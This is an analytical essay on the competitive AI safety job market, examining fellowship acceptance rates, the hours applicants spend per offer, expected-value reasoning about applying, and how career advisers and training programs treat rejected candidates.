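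This applicant had a first-author paper and full marks on the coding test, so most people should expect fewer offers. But the log shows why applying widely can make sense even for strong candidates. The applicant believed ERA accepted about 1% of applicants and MATS about 8%, but of the two, ERA made the offer.

Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 would have spent a combined 19,300 hours or so applying, or 153 hours per offer, if all 2,203 spent four hours on the general application and the 804 who reached the mentors' stage spent another 13 hours each. A three-month fellowship at 40 hours a week is about 480 hours, so the combined application time per offer would be nearly a third of the time a fellow spends in the program.

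This estimate combines one person's log with another cohort's numbers. If the average applicant worked half as long, applicants would have spent about 76 hours per offer. But the estimate leaves out tests, interviews and the time of referees and reviewers. MATS's new central review probably saved applicants a lot of time, because most of them never reached the stage with the longest forms. If all 2,203 applicants had spent the extra 13 hours, the total would have been 297 hours per offer.

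Some candidates found other uses for the work they put into applications. The applicant who kept the log reused polished answers from the MATS form elsewhere. *Honest take on AI safety programs* describes how its writer, whom almost every program had rejected, developed an idea from a SPAR work test into a paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

### Whether one more application is worth it

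Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* offers a calculator that treats an application as a bet. The calculation amounts to:

Expected value = P × (F + I − A) + L − C

- P is the applicant's chance of getting in.
- F is the financial value of the fellowship: a stipend of £6,000 or £8,000, plus about £1,500 in travel, housing and meals.
- I is the value the applicant puts on everything else, such as mentoring, contacts and doing good.
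- A is the value of what they would do instead of the fellowship, such as their current job.
- L is the value of what they learn by applying, which Pivotal sets at £10.
- C is the cost of applying: the hours it takes multiplied by the value of an hour.

One of Pivotal's examples is an early-career professional with a 10% chance of getting into the fellowship. This person would earn £16,000 by staying in their job, values the fellowship's other benefits at £10,000 and would receive £7,500 in stipend and expenses. The application takes three hours, which they value at £60 each. The result is 0.10 × (7,500 + 10,000 − 16,000) + 10 − 180, or −£20, so applying isn't quite worthwhile. If they finish in two hours, the result rises to £40.

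The bet would break even if the professional valued the other benefits at £10,200 instead of £10,000. Nobody can estimate the value of mentoring and contacts that precisely, so the calculator can't settle a case this close. It gives a clearer answer for Pivotal's other example, an undergraduate with a 2% chance who would give up only £3,000 of part-time earnings. The undergraduate comes out £180 ahead, and would still gain with a chance as low as 0.6%.

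A discouraged job seeker objected in the comments that many people are already making as many applications as they have energy for. For them, making one application means giving up another. The undergraduate's application is worth £260 before subtracting the cost of time. If an application elsewhere would take the same four hours and be worth £300, it should come first.

Pivotal replied that people can include much of this in the value they put on their time, and that what they would otherwise do during the fellowship matters more, because the fellowship lasts over 100 times as long as the application. That is a good answer for someone deciding whether to leave a job, but it is less useful to someone choosing between two fellowships, since both would replace the same job.

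The job seeker also suspected that a few exceptional applicants have a good chance and most have almost none. If 1,000 people apply for 35 places, the acceptance rate is 3.5%. But if 70 of them each have a 45% chance, the other 930 share the remaining three or four places and have a chance of about 0.4% each. At that chance, even the undergraduate's application loses about £23. Pivotal acknowledges that people find their own chances hard to judge, and worries both about capable people who underestimate themselves and about people who ignore how competitive the program is.

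Rejection is also emotionally hard. Pivotal suggested that an unemployed person who hates applying could value their time at £200 an hour. At that rate, the undergraduate's result falls from +£180 to −£540. Two people with the same chances can therefore get opposite results from the calculator, depending on how much they dislike applying.

Pivotal was recruiting for its own fellowship, and its closing advice favors applying. It tells readers who feel that a "don't apply" result is wrong to apply anyway, and readers who doubt an "apply" result to trust the numbers. The calculator counts only the applicant's own gains and losses. An extra application doesn't create an extra place, so whoever gets in displaces someone else. The field benefits only if the new fellow is better than the person they displaced, or would otherwise have done less useful work.

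### Trying again

Reapplying to MATS is common, and returning applicants do better than first-time applicants. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), a page on the unsigned website that analyzed MATS's selection.

The page attributes most of this difference to the early stages, but the figures in its table suggest that mentors' choices mattered at least as much. In the empirical track, 49% of returning applicants and 31% of first-timers reached the mentors. Of the applicants who reached them, mentors ranked 26% of the returning applicants and 15% of the first-timers. Returning applicants were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to reach the mentors, and about 1.8 times as likely to be ranked once they did.

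By that point, the two groups had almost the same average application score (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors apparently saw something that the score didn't measure. Returning applicants may have chosen more suitable streams, or some mentors may have remembered them.

The form asked only whether people had applied before, so some of the returning applicants may have been former fellows. A commenter on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS. If a dozen of the 86 returning applicants ranked by mentors were former fellows, the rate for the others would be about 13%, still twice the rate for first-timers.

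Stronger applicants are probably more likely to try again, so reapplying doesn't necessarily double a person's chances. Mentors still left about 85% of returning applicants unranked.

Others move from one fellowship to the next. In the dataset of 647 fellows, 12.4% had done another fellowship before the one that put them in the sample, slightly more than the share who did another afterwards. Thirteen people did both. The share with more than one fellowship was highest at IAPS and the Talos Network, a European policy program. It was 32% at Talos, and IAPS had only 12 fellows in the data. The true shares may be higher, because people often leave less competitive programs off their LinkedIn profiles.

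The commenter who had counted repeat MATS fellows wasn't worried and compared them to undergraduates who do several internships. Another commenter wondered how many people take a second fellowship mainly for the money. The data don't show whether a repeat fellow was still learning or couldn't find a job. Either way, about one place in eight in this sample went to someone who had already done a fellowship, which left fewer for newcomers.

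### Working without a place

Some people do research on a grant while they look for a job, though this may have become less common among MATS alumni. In the 2025 survey of MATS alumni, about 18 of 20 respondents from the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 programs had received funding since leaving, compared with about 16 of 63 from the winter 2024–25 and summer 2025 programs. But the later groups had had less time to get funding, more of them may have gone straight into jobs, and the analysis counted blank answers as no funding. The results don't show how much of the funding paid for independent research, and the survey didn't include applicants MATS rejected, who would find grants harder to get.

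Others work for free. *Stop applying and get to work* describes a full-time career change that began in March 2025. After about seven months spent mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, the writer came to think that applying rewarded looking competent over being competent, and began offering specific help to existing projects instead. The writer could afford this because of a place at the EA Hotel, which gives free or cheap room and board to people working on such projects.

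The post and its comments mention two volunteers for whom this worked. One started at AISafety.info and now works at Redwood, an AI safety research organization. The other did so well that the head of the group behind AISafety.com handed the group over to him. However, people are more likely to remember volunteers who succeeded than those who worked for months and got nothing. One commenter thought the approach was a poor fit for policy advocacy, because newcomers without contacts or credentials struggle to get started and can do harm.

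Marais, the web designer who still had no paid contract after six months, had also worked for free, redesigning the events page of AISafety.com and rebuilding another group's whole website. She took a course, went to conferences and treated her paid work as a side project. She worried that few people would get even as far as she had, and had heard rumors of organizations exploiting people who felt they had to work for free to get hired.

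### Degrees and ordinary jobs

Graduate study gives people a few years of funding and time to publish, but it doesn't guarantee a job. A PhD student about to graduate wrote in *job diary* (February 2026) that finding work in AI alignment was extremely challenging. The student had learned from fine-tuning language models how much safety research depends on engineering, such as making experiments run faster and working out why they crash. A doctorate may not provide much practice in this kind of engineering.

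People who take or keep ordinary jobs often still do some AI safety work on the side. One reader of *Stop applying and get to work* couldn't afford to quit their job, but had organized mentoring programs and led a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program. This reader still applied for suitable roles, preferring to spend 40 hours a week on AI safety rather than on a regular job. A software engineer who commented on Marais's account volunteered for a group working on AI and animals but struggled to contribute much alongside a full-time job. The engineer would happily have taken a large pay cut to do such work full-time. Another commenter, from a product background, was looking at trust and safety roles in ordinary companies.

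Most of these people don't appear in counts of the AI safety workforce or in lists of rejected applicants who are still trying. Some of them may do useful work in their ordinary jobs, especially in government or corporate security.

Very few fellows seem to take non-safety jobs at AI companies. Rejected applicants may do so more often, since their other options are worse, but there is no figure for how many do.

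### Who can afford to keep trying

If each application has a 10% chance of success and there are three rounds a year, someone who can keep trying for one year has a 27% chance of getting a place (1 − 0.9³). An equally capable person who can keep trying for two years has a 47% chance. If the second person has more time only because of savings or family support, the field is partly selecting for money.

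A commenter on Marais's account was worried because she had watched talented professionals spend months learning, networking and volunteering, then leave for other sectors. One of her own career mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income. Marais replied that some selection for people who can tolerate uncertainty might be appropriate in a field that depends on a small group of donors. But people who can tolerate uncertainty may still be unable to afford to go without an income.

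In the comments on *Stop applying and get to work*, one person advised saving enough to last at least six months longer than planned, preferably a year. Another had worked full-time on AI risk for five years without a salary and used up most of their savings. A third had seen people pressured into quitting jobs or degrees to prove their commitment, even though quitting would have put their families in financial trouble.

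People outside the US and the UK often risk more. One applicant in South Africa, who described the experience in *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, applied to every open fellowship. Several rejected the application before MATS accepted it in mid-November. The applicant resigned the following Monday and gave up a flat to move abroad. The move went well, and the applicant and a co-author gave the first spotlight talk at the MATS symposium and submitted a paper to NeurIPS. But an offer like that may be of little use to someone who can't give up a job and a home for a temporary place.

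Some applicants aren't eligible to compete. In *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, lamparita (2026), a forum user from Latin America, asked whether moving to the US was necessary to make a difference, since many influential policy jobs require US citizenship. A commenter on *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that the few programs open to people worldwide are for technical applicants, which leaves governance researchers in poorer countries with almost nothing to apply for.

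Long searches also wear people down. One person looking for operations work at organizations like these had been unemployed for 15 months. They refused to give up but didn't judge people who did. Mistakes by programs can make rejection worse. According to the application log, one program told everyone they had reached the next round, then rejected many of them an hour later and again the following week.

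The closest survey evidence on morale comes from people already working in AI safety or similar fields. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (August 2026) cites a survey of about 80 people in AI safety and other fields that try to do a lot of good, such as animal welfare. Of these, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and the survey doesn't show how many had left or whether competition for jobs was a reason. A survey of rejected applicants a year or two after they applied could cover both questions.

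## How career advisers and training programs responded

Hoskin invited questions from readers in *We're the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, and several of her colleagues helped answer them. In September 2023, someone who had applied to at least five fellowships wrote that many people had got the message to work on AI safety, but that there seemed to be far too few mentors and paid jobs. This person estimated that the fellowships had between six and 31 applicants per place, and asked what advice the team had for people who felt disenchanted because they couldn't make progress.

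### What the advisers said in 2023

The advisers agreed that there were too few places. They accepted that the shortage of mentors reduced the value of one more person entering technical research, but thought people who suited the work should often still try. They said the shortage mattered much less for people who worked on governance or who came in through academia or software engineering, two routes they recommended over fellowships. Someone who never got a safety job would still have useful skills. A machine learning engineer, for example, could advise policymakers, move into information security or donate part of a high salary.

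To balance supply and demand, advisers at 80,000 Hours were looking for older people who could mentor others, and were talking to people who might start organizations.

One adviser suggested that applicants not conclude much until ten applications in a row had failed to produce an interview, and then build skills in industry. How much an applicant can learn from ten failures depends on how many applicants get interviews. In summer 2026, about 24% of MATS applicants got an interview, a work test or other serious consideration. At that rate, an average applicant would have only a 7% chance of ten failures in a row (0.764¹⁰ ≈ 0.07). If employers interview 3% of applicants, the chance is 74%, and an applicant can learn very little from ten failures.

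The advice about governance now looks doubtful, at least for fellowships. In summer 2026, policy applicants to MATS were less likely to get an offer than empirical applicants. Gertler reports in *Building the field of AI safety* that a single round of the IAPS policy fellowship drew thousands of applications. Ordinary government jobs may still be easier to get.

Engineering experience provides an income and a good alternative career, but it doesn't guarantee a job in AI safety. The machine learning engineer who replied to Hobbhahn in 2023 had been rejected by many safety organizations despite having led a team.

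### What advisers say now

In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* still listed the difficulty of getting a job among the drawbacks of this career path, and attributed it to a shortage of managers. It also described tests that people can try before they spend months applying. For example, Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview an engineer who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. AI agents can now do much of this work, so passing such a test is probably weaker evidence of skill than it used to be.

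80,000 Hours has changed its message about fellowships more. In its 2025 survey, leaders of AI safety organizations most often recommended BlueDot courses for building skills, followed by five fellowships, including MATS and GovAI. 80,000 Hours sent this list to its newsletter readers and told them that they often just needed to be "agentic and willing to skill up". The leaders were describing good preparation, not the chance of getting in. The newsletter has more than 500,000 subscribers, and the job board then had a little over 300 AI safety roles. If 1% of subscribers had looked for such a role, there would have been about 17 people per role.

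80,000 Hours now also puts more emphasis on jobs outside research. Its cofounder Benjamin Todd told Qureshi (2026) that organizations were short of people for operations, communications and policy, and that newcomers could get such jobs in a couple of months. Some surely do, but Marais had no paid contract after six months, and one experienced professional spent eight months in the hiring process for one job.

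Gertler recommends field-building even to people who could do research. While thousands of people were applying for the IAPS fellowship, only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Recommending field-building is a sensible response to this shortage, but it weakens the case advisers made in 2023, when they could recommend machine learning partly because it leads to other good jobs. Gertler acknowledges that field-building experience is less useful outside AI safety, so someone who tries it and fails may have fewer alternatives.

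Other advisers put less weight on specialist jobs. An adviser at Probably Good, another careers nonprofit, told someone asking about work without a degree that jobs at effective altruist organizations weren't the only way to do good. The adviser still thought some were worth applying for, because work tests and interviews were unlikely to be wasted effort. 80,000 Hours also says it doesn't think everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

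### MATS's defense, three years later

Critics had already accused MATS of producing more researchers than there were jobs. In May 2023, Kidd called this a real concern but gave several reasons to expect alumni would find useful work.

He pointed out that alumni were creating jobs themselves. They had started three teams that hired other people: Apollo Research, Leap Labs and a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Apollo grew to about 19 people by 2025, and MATS says 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have founded AI safety organizations. If ten of every 100 alumni started organizations in pairs, and each of the five organizations grew to seven people, roughly the average for new organizations outside government in 2025, they would create 25 jobs besides the founders' own. Those jobs would help, but there would be far too few for the other 90 alumni, who would also have to compete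 with outsiders for them.

Kidd also expected more employers and funders to enter the field, and eventually they did. The Long-Term Future Fund ran short of money that summer, but at least 40 organizations started in 2023 and 2024, and philanthropic spending grew several times over.

Finally, he argued that alumni who returned to academia or industry still counted as successes if they did more work relevant to alignment or gained skills that could get them hired later. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have checked how many did either. The median fellow in 2023 was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and could return to a promising career fairly easily. The argument is less reassuring for someone who leaves a job in mid-career.

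In 2023, MATS also made itself less attractive than comparable industry programs to discourage people who might end up making AI more capable. It paid much less than an industry internship, required knowledge equivalent to an introductory AI safety course and asked demanding application questions. For autumn 2026, MATS advertises a one-to-two-hour application and welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience. The fellowship pays $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel.

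### More places and shorter applications

The autumn 2026 cohort is part of MATS's move from two programs a year to three. If each takes about 120 people, MATS will train 120 more fellows a year. That is nearly as many as the 130 jobs the technical workforce added each year by McAleese's estimates, which miss a lot of hiring. More places help people who couldn't get training, but they also produce more job seekers.

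SPAR's remote, part-time projects let people try research without moving or leaving a job. Someone who learns that research doesn't suit them has lost a few hours a week for a few months.

Programs have also reduced the time it takes to apply. Pivotal shortened its forms after learning from its expected-value calculator how much applicants' time mattered. The main form should now take most people less than an hour, and each mentor's section 15 to 30 minutes. MATS's central review also saves applicants time.

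A shorter general application could save applicants a lot of time. The earlier estimate for MATS's summer 2026 round was about 153 hours of applicants' time per offer, assuming each general application took four hours. If it took an hour and a half and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 109 hours per offer. A shorter form may attract more people, but even with 3,000 extra applicants, the total would stay below 153 hours per offer if the same number reached the mentors' stage, which has the longest forms. However, the acceptance rate would fall from 5.7% to 2.4%.

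### Programs for people outside research

The Generator Residency, which opened for applications in spring 2026, helps generalists launch a new project within three months. MATS added a Founding and Field-Building track for autumn. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* welcomed both but thought results would take time. MATS's autumn fellows started only at the end of September, so there is little to judge yet.

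Neither program is mainly a route into ordinary operations jobs. Another commenter on the same post suggested an operations fellowship that would place people in entry-level jobs through a single hiring round for many employers. The commenter added that this might be harder to run than a research fellowship, because bad operations work could do real damage to the organization, while a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

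Successif gives one-to-one guidance to experienced professionals who want to move into technical or governance work on AI risk, and High Impact Professionals also offers advising. The interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* suggest that demand for such help is high, because organizations that match candidates with employers reported trouble keeping up. Advice can help these professionals describe their experience in terms employers recognize, but it helps much less when employers don't know how to assess their profession.

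### How programs treat the people they reject

A rejected applicant who compared letters from 20 organizations found that almost all advised applying again. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is frustrating advice for someone who has already taken its courses. The applicant argued that programs should distinguish people who narrowly missed a place from those who need more training, applied to the wrong track or are unlikely ever to be a good fit.

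Some programs already tailor their rejection letters to the applicant. ML4Good, which runs introductory training camps, has seven versions, including one that encourages overqualified applicants to teach. Lateral Workshop tells its strongest rejected applicants that they came close. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and one person who reached the third stage got long, personal comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model. Other programs still send a few generic sentences. In September 2026, an applicant published two templates that any program could use.

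Seven people in the *New talent* interviews named better feedback for applicants as one of the field's biggest opportunities. Without it, applicants can't tell whether they lack a skill, described it badly or applied at the wrong time. But detailed feedback takes staff time and can create legal risks if it suggests discrimination. As a compromise, an organization can describe what strong and weak applications looked like to everyone it rejected at the same stage. At least one organization has tried something similar.

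Candidates rarely get to give feedback in return. One interviewee kept quiet about a bad hiring process because the same organization might later provide a reference or talk to other employers. An intermediary could collect such complaints and pass them on anonymously, but there is no sign that one does.

Programs refer applicants to one another on a small scale. Some application forms ask for permission to share data with other organizations, and at least one person was invited to apply for jobs this way. Horizon's career accelerator invites its top rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington and puts them on lists for employers. Most programs probably couldn't afford to do this, and they may not trust one another's judgment enough to accept referred candidates without reassessing them.

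Shared lists of candidates are further along. 80,000 Hours' *Fill out this census* asked people interested in reducing AI risk for information it could share with organizations it thought were doing good work. In 2026, 80,000 Hours moved this collection to its own user portal. It also has a team that searches for candidates for employers, and that summer it advertised for someone to improve the team's data, which it called the team's biggest constraint. These lists mostly contain self-reported information. A list of applicants whom MATS mentors had ranked but couldn't take would be more useful to employers, because someone qualified had already assessed them. People are working on a shared database of rejected applicants, but it wasn't publicly available by September 2026.

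Joint recruitment has barely started, although Astra accepted one applicant's coding score and references from MATS. A common application could save far more work, but a capable person who scored badly on the shared test would lose their chance at every program.

### Who pays when candidates fail

Advisers and training programs get credit for attracting people, while candidates bear most of the burden when an attempt fails. The figures these organizations publish partly support this complaint. 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising* reports that 95% of the people advised would recommend the service to a friend, and that 76% said they had changed their plans to something with a higher impact. Someone who decides to enter AI safety, spends a year applying and gives up could be counted in both groups.

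Gertler uses job outcomes to make the case for BlueDot. More than 7,000 people have taken part in its courses or other work, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. He argues that if BlueDot made each of these people about 10% more likely to enter the field, its seven staff are responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. But 1,000 people would be about 90% of the workforce McAleese counted in 2025, so either the two define AI safety work differently or McAleese's count must miss many people. Gertler also leaves out the time the other 6,000 participants spent, and he gives BlueDot full credit even for posts that an equally good person would otherwise have filled.

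Recruitment bonuses have a similar bias. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it accepts. If Pivotal rejects the person, the recommender loses nothing, but the applicant has spent hours applying.

Pivotal and MATS publish acceptance rates, and 80,000 Hours tells people to expect rejections, so a complaint that advisers hide the competition would go too far. Advisers at 80,000 Hours said in 2023 that they discussed other careers with people whose applications had failed. In the same discussion, the head of its website admitted that career outcomes are hard to track and often take years to appear. Pivotal reports high satisfaction scores but warns that such scores are easy to game and don't measure the impact of research.

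A defender of the advisers could reply that a small chance of a very valuable career justifies many failed attempts. Suppose 100 people each spend 500 hours trying to enter the field, which fits the "hundreds of hours" that most interviewed professionals reported. Together they spend 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. If five get jobs and stay for ten years, the field gains up to 50 years of work.

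The field gains that much only if the five posts would otherwise have stayed empty. If someone else would have filled each post, and the new person is 10% more productive, the field gains the equivalent of only five years of work, a fifth of what the candidates spent. To break even, the five would have to be 50% more productive than the people they displaced. The reply is therefore much stronger for a job like the one at IAPS, which drew few qualified applicants, than for a fellowship with a long waiting list. Candidates also spend some of the 25 years learning skills they can use elsewhere, so the attempts are less wasteful than they look.

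The field can come out ahead even if 95 of 100 candidates don't get a job. A full-time adviser at 80,000 Hours has about 400 calls a year. If 5% of the people advised later do excellent work in AI safety, the adviser has helped 20 people and can reasonably consider the year a success. But each candidate has only one career, and someone with children or little savings may sensibly refuse a bet that looks good to the adviser.

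To judge that bet, candidates would need to know how many people like them tried to enter the field, how many had a paid job after one and two years, and how much time and income they gave up. Advisers would have to report results separately for groups such as new graduates, software engineers and former civil servants, because an overall average could mislead people in each group. They would also need to report how many people they lost contact with, since those who gave up are probably less likely to answer a survey.

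80,000 Hours has advised thousands of people, so it could probably collect enough data to estimate how many job seekers find AI safety work. If it followed 1,000 people who had decided to look for such work and 10% found it, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. For a group of 100 with the same success rate, the margin would be about 6 points. Even with the smaller group, a new graduate could learn whether the chance of finding a job is closer to one in ten or one in two.
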